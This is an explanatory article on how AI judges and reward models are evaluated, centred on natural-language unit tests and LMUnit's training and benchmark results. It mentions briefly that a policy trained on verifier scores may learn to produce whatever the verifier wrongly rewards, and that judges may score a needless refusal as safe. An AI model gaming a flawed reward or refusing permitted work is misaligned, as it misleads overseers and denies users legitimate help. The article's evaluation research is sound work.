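# Natural-language unit tests and chain-of-thought reasoning for more reliable AI judges

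## Verifiers and how their reliability is measured

A verifier is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score or verdict on the response. The response usually comes from a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that generates text. Such a system can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, with equal fluency, so its answers need to be checked. A few tasks have exact checkers. For example, the program Lean can confirm that a formal mathematical proof is valid. Most requests have no such checker, and human graders are slow and expensive, so developers have a model grade another model's output or its own.

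*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists the main uses of verifiers. Developers rank competing models by having a verifier grade their answers to a shared set of prompts. They also use a verifier's scores as rewards in training, which makes the model being trained (the policy) more likely to write responses that score well. When a model is answering a user, they use a verifier to choose among several candidate responses. The effect of a verifier's errors depends on the use. In a ranking, random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but when a verifier is selecting a response, a single error can give the user a wrong answer. In training, the policy may learn to produce more of whatever the verifier wrongly rewards.

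### Judges and reward models

A reward model is a verifier trained to output a number, often from human preferences. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the standard recipe. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers then take a copy of a language model, replace the part that would predict the next word with a part that outputs a single number r, and adjust the copy until its numbers fit the choices people made. The fit assumes that the chance of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is

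exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. These chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them, and a reward of 4.2 means little by itself.

A judge is a language model used as a verifier, and it gives its verdict in text. It needs no special training, only instructions, such as to grade the answer to a question from 1 to 10. Developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new data. The distinction between judges and reward models has been getting less clear for years, because developers also train judges to grade answers and use their verdicts as training rewards.

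### One response or two

A judge can score each response alone (pointwise judging) or compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one (pairwise judging). Pairwise judging doesn't require the judge to keep a consistent scale across thousands of responses, but it introduces position bias, a tendency to favor the response in a particular position. Careful users therefore run every pair twice, with the order swapped. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, while pointwise judging takes 16.

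A judge's reliability can depend heavily on whether it scores responses separately or compares them directly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses both ways. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs. When asked which response was better, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Choosing by separate scores captured 21.1% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while choosing by direct comparison captured 61.2%. The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflates both of these percentages, and direct comparison did not keep its advantage in every stricter test with four candidates.

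The common benchmarks for verifiers use these formats too. RewardBench pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response and counts a win when the chosen one scores higher, so guessing earns 50%. In RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier must pick the one correct response among four, so guessing earns 25%. It also adds a set of questions with several equally good answers, all of which should outscore the wrong ones. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one from the same model, while MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot conversations, uses human preferences as the answer key.

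Scores on some of these benchmarks have risen quickly. When JudgeBench appeared in 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. In spring 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves little room to distinguish the best judges.

### Reading a score from probabilities

Before writing each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model judge computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the next token is the grade, these probabilities give a distribution over the possible grades. The judge usually reports only the most likely grade, which discards the rest of the distribution. The expected score uses the whole distribution by averaging all the possible grades, each weighted by its probability.

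Suppose a judge grades two essays from 1 to 9. For essay A, it gives a 50% probability to a 7, 40% to an 8 and 10% to a 6. For essay B, it gives 50% to a 7, 40% to a 5 and 10% to a 6. The essays tie if each gets its most likely grade, which is 7 for both, but their expected scores are 7.3 for A and 6.1 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely grade with the expected score on RewardBench and MT-Bench, using four judges. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With GPT-4o grading responses one at a time and writing no explanation, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. The most likely grade produced a tie on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o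 and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better response about 70% of the time, whereas a tie earns half credit.

Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study do not expose token probabilities. One substitute is to ask the judge to state a probability in words. In Landesberg's data, the stated probabilities tracked outcomes better than the token probabilities did, with an average error of 0.12 compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

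### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier that passes or fails responses can reject a good one or accept a bad one. "Correct passed" (the true positive rate) is the share of good responses it accepts, and "flawed caught" (the true negative rate) is the share of bad responses it rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two rates, which makes it misleading when good responses are rare.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 responses, of which 20 are correct. If it passes 90% of the correct responses (18) and 20% of the wrong ones (16), it judges 82 of the 100 correctly, but only 18 of the 34 it passes are correct, or 53%. Reducing the rate of false passes from 20% to 5% would let only 4 wrong responses through, so 18 of the 22 passed responses would be correct, or 82%. Passing all 20 correct responses while still passing 16 wrong ones would raise the share only to 20 of 36, or 56%.

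How often a pass is right depends on the mix of responses as well as on the verifier. If 80 of the 100 responses had been correct, the original verifier would have passed 72 correct responses and 4 incorrect ones, so 95% of its passes would have been right.

The two rates also depend on what the verifier is checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, and caught fewer of the errors when a stronger model had written the answers. The models are old by now, but the flawed-caught rate of any verifier tested on a weak model's mistakes will probably fall when a better model writes the answers.

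In practice, a judge's errors can run almost entirely in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of items overall. It credited 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

### Best-of-N and the generation-verification gap

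The simplest way to improve answers with a verifier is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its accuracy can't exceed the chance that at least one of the N responses is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as that chance minus the chance that the chosen response is correct. If ten samples include a correct answer on 80 out of 100 problems, and the verifier's pick is correct on 60, the gap is 20 percentage points. The paper proposes Weaver, a weighted ensemble of verifiers, to narrow this gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) uses the same name for the accuracy gained by filtering responses with a verifier, so a bigger gap is better under its definition.

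A perfect verifier has a gap of zero however hard the problems are, because the gap excludes problems that no sample solved. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a study of program writing, 57% of the tasks in one benchmark had no correct program among 500 attempts. The study checked each program by running test cases written by a model, and this lost correct programs in two ways. First, the selection rule made poor use of the test results, which lost 4.3 to 7.7 points. Second, some correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on the tests, so even the best possible rule would have stayed 5.4 to 18.6 points below the share of tasks with a correct candidate, and recovering that loss would require better tests.

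Ordinary validation can also miss how poorly a judge selects the best of several answers. On 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept, but its choices captured only 21% of the possible gain. Most of the variation was between prompts. The judge and reference scores were both higher for some prompts than for others, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and tied scores hid part of that remaining signal. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four top marks, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

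### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a judge reliable may mean that its verdicts match known answers, match human verdicts, match those of other judges, or stay the same when it judges the same input again. A judge often does well by one of these measures and poorly by another.

The simplest measure of a verifier's reliability is its accuracy against known answers, which are often available for mathematics and code. For advice and essays, which have no answer key, researchers usually measure the verifier's agreement with human raters instead.

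Cohen's kappa corrects for the part of that agreement that is due to chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Chance can't explain the whole drop, because at the chance level of one third that they cite, 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest may come from pairs that humans called ties, which the raw percentage leaves out and the kappa presumably includes.

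Human labels are an unreliable standard. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite agreement between human annotators of 63% on MT-Bench and 66% on another dataset. Sometimes there is no right answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, describe two home-workout plans on which 19 judges split 8 to 11. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the other more insightful. The judges agreed on how the plans differed but not on which difference mattered more, and a human label on such a pair would record one person's priorities.

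Agreement among judges is easy to measure because it needs no labels, but it can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two judges each pass or fail ten responses. One is wrong on responses 1 and 2, and the other on responses 3 and 4. Each is 80% accurate, and they agree on six of the ten. If a new instruction makes both judges wrong on responses 1 and 2 and right on the rest, their agreement rises from 60% to 100%, but each is still 80% accurate.

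Real judges can share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on seven sets of responses that humans had rated on graded scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Noisy labels, or a shared habit of grading low, could explain part of that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences and scored them against the majority vote of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself.

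Consistency on repetition is even weaker evidence. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. The small model Qwen 3 8B came close to this in tests by Norman and colleagues. Its repeatability was 0.992 out of 1, but it had the worst position bias of all 21 judges and one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Inconsistency is more informative, because a judge that reverses its choice when the order changes must be wrong at least once if one response is better. Feng and colleagues check for such reversals, and for circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges in their study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

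Measuring how often a judge is wrong, and in which direction, requires knowing the right answers. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can replace them. Zhu calculated a standard measure of internal consistency on the Haiku judge's verdicts and got 0.5223, then calculated it on verdicts with no errors and got 0.5231. The measure reflected the set of answers and almost nothing about the judge.

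Much of the recent work on making a single verifier more reliable focuses on two methods. Natural-language unit tests replace one overall grade with short, checkable questions about the response, such as "Does it state the dose?" A judge or a specially trained model such as LMUnit then scores the response on each question. In chain-of-thought verification, the verifier writes out its reasoning about the response before scoring it.

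## What a natural-language unit test is and how a model learns to score one

A natural-language unit test is a question u about a response. A verifier takes u, the prompt p and the response r, and computes a score f(u, p, r) for how well the response satisfies the test. A model that gives an overall grade has no u, so it must infer what a good response would contain. A rubric consists of the tests that apply to one response, any weights on them, and a rule for passing.

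Global tests apply to every prompt, while query-specific tests apply to only one. Contextual AI's *Introducing LMUnit*, which presented natural-language unit tests and a model for scoring them, gives "Does the response maintain a formal style?" as an example of a global test. For a request to describe the basketball player Stephen Curry's legacy, a query-specific test could check whether the response mentions that Curry is the greatest shooter in the league's history.

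In its documentation, Contextual AI advises developers to cover one quality per test and to word the test so that "yes" is the good answer. A compound test such as "Is it accurate and concise?" has no clear answer when a response is accurate but long. The company's model, LMUnit, scores a response on each test from 1 (fails) to 5 (fully satisfies), where 3 means acceptable with some issues. Developers who need a pass-or-fail result can count any score above 2.5 as a pass.

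### Code tests, overall grades and reference answers

The term "unit test" comes from software, where it means a test that runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. The computer makes this comparison exactly, so a wrong verdict comes from a mistake in the test.

Faulty tests are common. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a benchmark in which models repair real software. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, all ones that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working code. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail.

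Models that write code tests make mistakes too. Of the 14,320 model-written tests in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 623 (4.4%) expected a result that the reference program did not produce. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), a sample of 100 invalid tests included 28 that required behavior absent from the specification. Tests can also be too lenient. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 papers, warns that a test's expected result can match a faulty program's output, so the test misses the bug.

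A natural-language test can be wrong in all of these ways. A good answer that never ranks Curry first among shooters would lose points on the Curry test. The model that scores the test can also be wrong, even when the test is fine. Zhu's Haiku judge had simple checklists and still gave credit for about a tenth of the missing items. Natural-language tests can, however, cover qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation suits a beginner.

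A single overall grade mixes several judgments. An accurate but confusing answer and a clear but inaccurate one might both get 3 out of 5, and a developer could not tell from the grade which fault to fix. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) suggest that models grade inconsistently on a five-point scale because a heading such as "fluency" covers several distinct criteria and nothing clearly separates a 3 from a 4. A yes-or-no question such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leaves much less room for interpretation.

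An overall grade has the advantage that it can reflect any fault the judge notices, while a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a score can mislead when the rubric omits an important requirement, even if the accompanying feedback is fluent. The two can also be hard to distinguish. One of LMUnit's global tests is "Is the response helpful?", which is hardly narrower than a request for an overall grade.

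A reference answer is an example of a good response that a judge compares with the response it is grading. This works well for questions with one right answer, but an excellent response to an open request, such as a speech or a travel plan, may look nothing like the example. A test specifies only a property that the response needs, so good responses can differ in every other way. Developers can also give the judge both a test and a reference answer that satisfies it.

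### From testing models to testing responses

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues brought unit testing to language models with a method called CheckList. They tested a model on many inputs, each aimed at one skill and usually with a known answer. To test models that label a sentence's sentiment, they filled templates with interchangeable words to make hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food." Commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

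CheckList's tests were still code tests, because the output was a label that a program could compare with the correct one. Free text has no such label, so by 2024 researchers were using a language model to answer yes/no questions about a single response.

One such method was TICK, by Cook and colleagues. Zhou and Tan (2026) class it among the simplest of the ten checklist methods they reimplement in their software library, *AutoChecklist*. One call to a model turns the prompt into yes/no questions, a judge answers them for the response, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Zhou and Tan reran it on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, with GPT-5 mini writing the questions and GPT-5 answering them. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. Counting each tie as half gives 82.5%, about what the older GPT-4o scored on the full benchmark by giving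 each response a single overall grade. 100 pairs are too few to rank the two methods, but the result gives no sign that splitting a judgment into questions is enough to improve it.

In CheckEval, people do more of the work. They choose the aspects of quality that matter, divide each into parts (for example, fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability) and write a starting question for each part. GPT-4o then adds variations and removes redundant or irrelevant questions. A judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

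Lee and colleagues used 12 judge models to compare CheckEval with G-Eval, an established method in which a judge gives a grade on a numerical scale. With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation with human ratings of summaries rose from 0.32 under G-Eval to 0.50 with CheckEval. With Mistral-Large, which was already the best judge under G-Eval, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. But when Mistral-Small judged chat replies, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

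Yes/no answers are coarse. If the first half of a long text is clear and the second half is muddled, neither answer to "Is the text clear?" is right. Two responses can also tie by satisfying the same number of questions, as 15 of Zhou and Tan's pairs did. LMUnit addresses both problems by training a model to give each test a graded score.

### How LMUnit gets its training data

In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) started from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open language model. They needed examples of responses scored against specific tests, but most existing datasets contained only overall ratings or choices between two responses. So they used a language model to produce new examples from existing prompts and responses, in three steps.

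The model first writes tests for each prompt. Its input sometimes includes one or two responses, which encourages it to write tests about details on which responses differ. A fixed set of global tests covers general qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

Next, the model writes contrastive responses, which are designed to satisfy the test to different degrees. For "Does it state the dose?", one response might give the exact dose, another might say "a low dose", and a third might omit it. Because the responses differ mainly in the tested quality, comparing them teaches the scorer what the test measures. In ordinary pairs of responses, the better one may also be longer or better written, and the scorer could learn to reward those traits instead.

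In the last step, the model writes a rationale for some of the examples that reasons through the test and ends with a score from 1 to 5. If the source dataset already had a score for an example, the new score must match it.

Some examples also include a scoring guide that describes what each score means for that test. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this a rubric, though the word more often refers to the whole set of tests. The final training data had about 13,000 synthetic examples with scoring guides and 11,000 synthetic pairs without them. Two existing datasets supplied another 60,000 examples, most of them from HelpSteer2, whose responses are rated on five qualities.

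The scoring guides made a large difference. Trained only on direct scores from the two existing datasets, the 70B model averaged 77.9 over six benchmarks. Adding the synthetic examples with guides raised that to 81.5, a gain of 3.5 points. Almost three quarters of the gain came from the two benchmarks that grade responses against detailed criteria.

Adding the synthetic examples that had no guides to HelpSteer2 lowered the average by 2.75 points when they were individual scores, but raised it by 4.0 points when they were pairs with a preferred response. A likely reason is that a model can identify which of two contrasting responses better satisfies a test, but without a guide its choice between scores of 3 and 4 is fairly arbitrary.

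### How LMUnit computes a score

LMUnit reads the prompt, the response and one test, and can then write a rationale or go straight to the score. Its main benchmark results come from going straight to the score, which takes only a few tokens of output. The model computes a probability P(k) for each possible score k from 0 to 6, and the result is the expected score:

ŷ = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 6 × P(6).

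The synthetic training scores run only from 1 to 5. The scale also has unused values below 1 and above 5, so the average can reach 1 or 5 without the model assigning all its probability to that score.

An example from Contextual AI's *LMUnit* software package shows how this works. The prompt is a question about which security checks keep a link between research databases and clinical systems compliant with HIPAA, a US health privacy law. The response opens with an irrelevant passage on how much a software company depends on its largest customers, then covers encryption, access controls and three kinds of required logs. The package includes one test for this response, which is about the logs. The other two tests below come from LMUnit's global set, and the probabilities are invented.

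| Test | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response specify minimum system logs required for compliance? | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Does the response directly address the prompt's query or topic? | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Is the response succinct without omitting essential information? | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

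With a threshold of 2.5, the response passes on logs and relevance but fails on succinctness. The three scores average about 3.0, which would suggest a mediocre response. A developer learns more from the separate scores, which suggest that the content on logs is mostly sound and that the response should be shorter.

LMUnit scores each test in a separate run, so it processes the prompt and response eight times for eight tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that this is still more efficient than having a judge write one rationale of 100 to 200 tokens, because models process input tokens in parallel but generate output tokens one at a time.

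### What the three losses teach

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. LMUnit's training combines three losses. The next-token loss is the one that developers normally use to train language models:

L_next = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | u, p, r, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the example's rationale and score. The loss is low when the model gives each of them a high probability, so minimizing it trains the model to write similar rationales and give the same scores. But the loss on a score doesn't depend on how close the wrong scores are to the right one. If the right score for the logs test is 5 and the model gives 5 a probability of 0.3, the loss on that token is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, whether the remaining 0.7 is on 4 or on 1.

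The squared-error loss compares the expected score ŷ with the right score y:

L_mse = (y − ŷ)².

If the remaining 70% is on 4, the expected score is 4.3 and the loss is 0.49. If that 70% is on 1, the expected score is 2.2 and the loss is 7.84. The model therefore learns that a score close to the correct one is better than a distant one. The loss also trains the same expected score that LMUnit later reports.

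The preference loss uses pairs of responses. When response 1 is the better one,

L_pref = −log σ(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

As in reward models, σ(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂) is the predicted probability that people prefer response 1. Suppose that cutting the irrelevant passage from the HIPAA response raises its succinctness score from 1.9 to 3.6. If the label says that the shorter version is better, the loss is 0.17. If the model had swapped the two scores, the loss would be 1.87. For a tie, the loss is (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)², which pushes the two scores together. The model can therefore learn to rank responses from preference data, even when nobody has scored them.

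The total loss is a weighted sum, αL_next + βL_mse + γL_pref. The extra losses helped the 8B model but made little difference to the 70B model. With the next-token loss alone, the 8B model averaged 74.6 over the six benchmarks. Adding squared error raised that to 77.8, and adding the preference loss lowered it slightly, to 77.4. The 70B model scored 81.2 with the next-token loss alone, 81.0 with squared error added, and 81.7 with all three losses, differences small enough to be noise. Apparently, the larger model had already learned from the next-token loss most of what it could learn from the squared error.

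### Benchmark results

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested LMUnit on six benchmarks. FLASK, which covers 12 skills, and BiGGen-Bench, which covers 77 tasks, measure the correlation between a verifier's scores and human scores, multiplied here by 100. The other four measure accuracy. InfoBench, a public set of instruction-following tasks, and the company's own set of tests on finance and engineering questions have pass-or-fail labels. RewardBench and LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, measure how often the verifier prefers the same response as people did.

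| Benchmark | LMUnit 70B, expected score | LMUnit 70B, most likely score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | 72.0 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| BiGGen-Bench | 67.7 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Company's own tests | 93.6 | 92.9 | 81.8 |
| InfoBench | 89.0 | 86.6 | 92.8 |
| RewardBench | 91.6 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| LFQA | 76.2 | 68.5 | 76.5 |
| Average | 81.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

LMUnit scored higher on FLASK and BiGGen-Bench than any other verifier in the comparison, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several trained judges, all of them models from 2024. Saad-Falcon and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. By then they had added the harder RewardBench 2, on which LMUnit also scored highest in their comparison.

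For the FLASK and BiGGen-Bench results, LMUnit received the benchmark's scoring guide and a reference answer as well as a short question. With the question alone, its correlations were 67.2 on FLASK and 61.0 on BiGGen-Bench. Both are below GPT-4o's figures in the table, although a fair comparison would give GPT-4o only the question too. On FLASK, most of the improvement came from the reference answer, and adding only the guide slightly lowered the correlation. On BiGGen-Bench, the guide helped more.

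The company's own set most directly measures how well a model scores written tests. It has 190 questions with about five tests each. LMUnit beat GPT-4o by nearly 12 points on this set, and model size made little difference, with the 8B version scoring 94.1. But on InfoBench, which also has pass-or-fail labels agreed by experts, GPT-4o was ahead by almost 4 points. LMUnit's developers built the set on which it did best, so its advantage on other people's tests could be much smaller.

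LMUnit scored 91.6 on RewardBench using a single broad test of whether the response was helpful, so that result is little evidence for the value of splitting a judgment into parts. It is evidence for the training and for using the expected score. Using the most likely score instead lowered the average over the six benchmarks by 6.1 points. More than half of that drop came from RewardBench, where accuracy fell by 21 points, while the average drop on the other five was only 3 points. Ties probably caused the large drop on RewardBench, because whole-number scoring often gives both responses in a pair the same score, as Wang and colleagues found with ordinary judges.

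### Do tests help people agree?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also studied whether tests make human judgments more consistent. Fifteen experienced annotators in three groups chose the better of two responses to each of 20 queries. The first group chose directly. Before choosing, the second group assessed each response against a five-point specification of quality, and the third answered four to eight tests per query that four experienced annotators had written.

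The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. For each query, it takes the share of all possible pairs of raters who made the same choice, and it averages this share over the queries to get P. The correction for chance is the same as in Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₑ is the agreement that random choices would produce if each option were as popular overall as it was in the data.

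| | Preference only | Quality specification | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Average agreement | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Queries with full agreement | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries with high disagreement | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A kappa of 0.04 means the annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict, even though their raw agreement was 71%. The two figures are consistent if each group had five people and "agreement" means the share of them in the majority, which is always at least 60%. On that reading, the first group split 3–2 on 12 queries, split 4–1 on 5 and was unanimous on 3. If five people had tossed coins instead, the expected counts would be 12.5, 6.25 and 1.25. The annotators were choosing between responses that differed in several ways, and they were not told which differences mattered.

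The tests gave the annotators a shared answer to that question. In 89% of cases, people in the test group chose the response that satisfied more tests. This explains the higher agreement, but agreement doesn't show that the tests covered every important fault. If the four test writers had overlooked one, all five annotators would probably have overlooked it too, and kappa would have been just as high. The study had no correct answers to check the choices against. It was also small, and the tests produced four more unanimous queries out of 20 than the specification did. Contextual AI employed the annotators as contractors and was selling the product that the study supported.

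CheckEval offers some independent evidence, mostly about agreement among models. When its 12 judges scored summaries, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.19 with G-Eval and 0.48 with the checklist. On chat replies, it was 0.34 with G-Eval and 0.45 with the checklist. When three people answered the checklist questions about the relevance of 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53, close to the 0.52 in Contextual AI's study. But the paper also cites a kappa of about 0.7 for the people who originally rated that set of summaries on a five-point scale. So careful raters can agree well without explicit tests, at least on a familiar task like judging summaries.

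### Do tests help developers find faults?

In LMUnit's other study, 16 researchers and engineers spent one or two days comparing LMUnit with an ordinary judge in their own work. They identified an average of 7.4 error modes (distinct ways responses went wrong) with LMUnit, compared with 3.2 with the judge. They also noted an average of 10.8 attributes of the responses with LMUnit, compared with 4.2. All 16 preferred LMUnit, and six reported that changes they made as a result raised their systems' scores by at least 10 points.

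The comparison favored LMUnit, because the ordinary judge gave only a verdict, response 1 or response 2, while LMUnit came with a list of tests, each marked as passed or failed. People will notice more attributes when they read such a list than when they read a single verdict. A fairer comparison would have used a judge asked to list the faults in each response. The study also counted the errors people reported without checking whether they were real. In one example from its materials, a response about electronic health records failed a test because it didn't discuss a particular US government plan, which the question hadn't mentioned. This looks more like a faulty test than a faulty response, but a developer could easily count it as an error mode.

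CheckList's user study was better designed to answer this question. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find bugs in the same model, which decided whether two questions meant the same thing. One group worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating. A second group received short descriptions of skills to test, such as handling negation, and found 5.5. A third group also received tools for generating examples and found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list of things to check. Participants rated the severity of their own findings, but the overall results were nearly identical when someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again.

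## Who writes the tests and how good they are

LMUnit can score a response against any test, so its accuracy depends on who writes the tests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared LMUnit's eight global tests with eight query-specific tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each prompt. LMUnit scored both responses in each RewardBench pair on every test, and the response with the higher average won.

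| Tests | All pairs (%) | Hard chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One global question, "Is the response helpful?" | 91.6 | 86.0 |
| Eight global tests | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| First query-specific test only | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Eight query-specific tests | 81.8 | 67.6 |

The global tests did better than the query-specific tests in every category of the benchmark. Their lead ranged from 4 points on easy chat pairs to 12 on hard chat pairs. Adding tests didn't help. One broad question did slightly better than eight global tests, and the first query-specific test did better alone than with the other seven.

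More specific tests may have done worse because small differences on several minor tests can outweigh a large difference on the one that matters most. Suppose a user asks about a drug's side effects in children. One response describes them correctly, while another is longer and better organized but describes the side effects in adults. A model that sees only the prompt might write tests such as whether the response lists common side effects or explains when to call a doctor. Both responses do well on these, and the polished one does slightly better. If the correct response leads by 2 points on the one test that mentions children but trails by 0.3 on each of the other seven, it loses by 0.1 points in total. If the model never writes the test about children, the correct response loses by more. A broad question about helpfulness avoids this problem, and so does an overall grade. RewardBench's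 hard chat pairs include many such cases, with trick questions and fluent answers to a slightly different request.

LMUnit's training could also explain part of the difference, since most of its training examples were rated on general qualities such as helpfulness. But in *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in an ordinary judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Its accuracy over 12 categories from three reward-model benchmarks averaged 87.0% when it judged directly and 78.5% when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt. On the hard chat pairs, it fell from 88.8% to 72.9%.

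Specific tests can work when the test writer knows what matters. RewardBench 2 has six categories, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced the question about helpfulness with one suited to each category. This raised the 70B LMUnit's score from 75.2 to 80.5. On the factual category, a question about false or unsupported claims raised accuracy from 71.6% to 84.6%. But developers rarely know so precisely what will distinguish two responses to a new prompt, and even these tailored questions could lower accuracy. Asking "Is the response safe?" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the safety category from 90.9% to 56.2%, perhaps because a needless refusal is also safe.

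Experts can write useful tests for single prompts too. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had several judges choose between a physician's response and a bad one. The judges were most accurate with the tests specific to each conversation, less accurate with broader tests that many conversations shared, and least accurate with no tests. Both responses often passed the broad tests, which produced ties. But the comparison was easy for the specific tests, because Dhole made the bad responses by telling a model to satisfy rubrics from unrelated conversations. Those responses were likely to miss what the physicians had asked for.

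### Human and model-written tests on the same pairs

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes the tests, with everything else kept the same. It used 1,147 difficult response pairs from three existing datasets with human preference labels. A pair could qualify because the prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated, or because a judge would need to check the reasoning behind the final answer. It could also qualify because the worse response looked better, meaning that it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting, or sounded more confident and professional.

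Nine expert annotators wrote the rubrics from the instruction alone, so they couldn't tailor a test to either response. Two annotators worked separately on each prompt. A senior reviewer then merged their versions and kept only the tests with consensus. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no tests, and some tests cover unstated needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric.

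| Judge | No rubric (%) | Self-written (%) | Human-written (%) | Human minus self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
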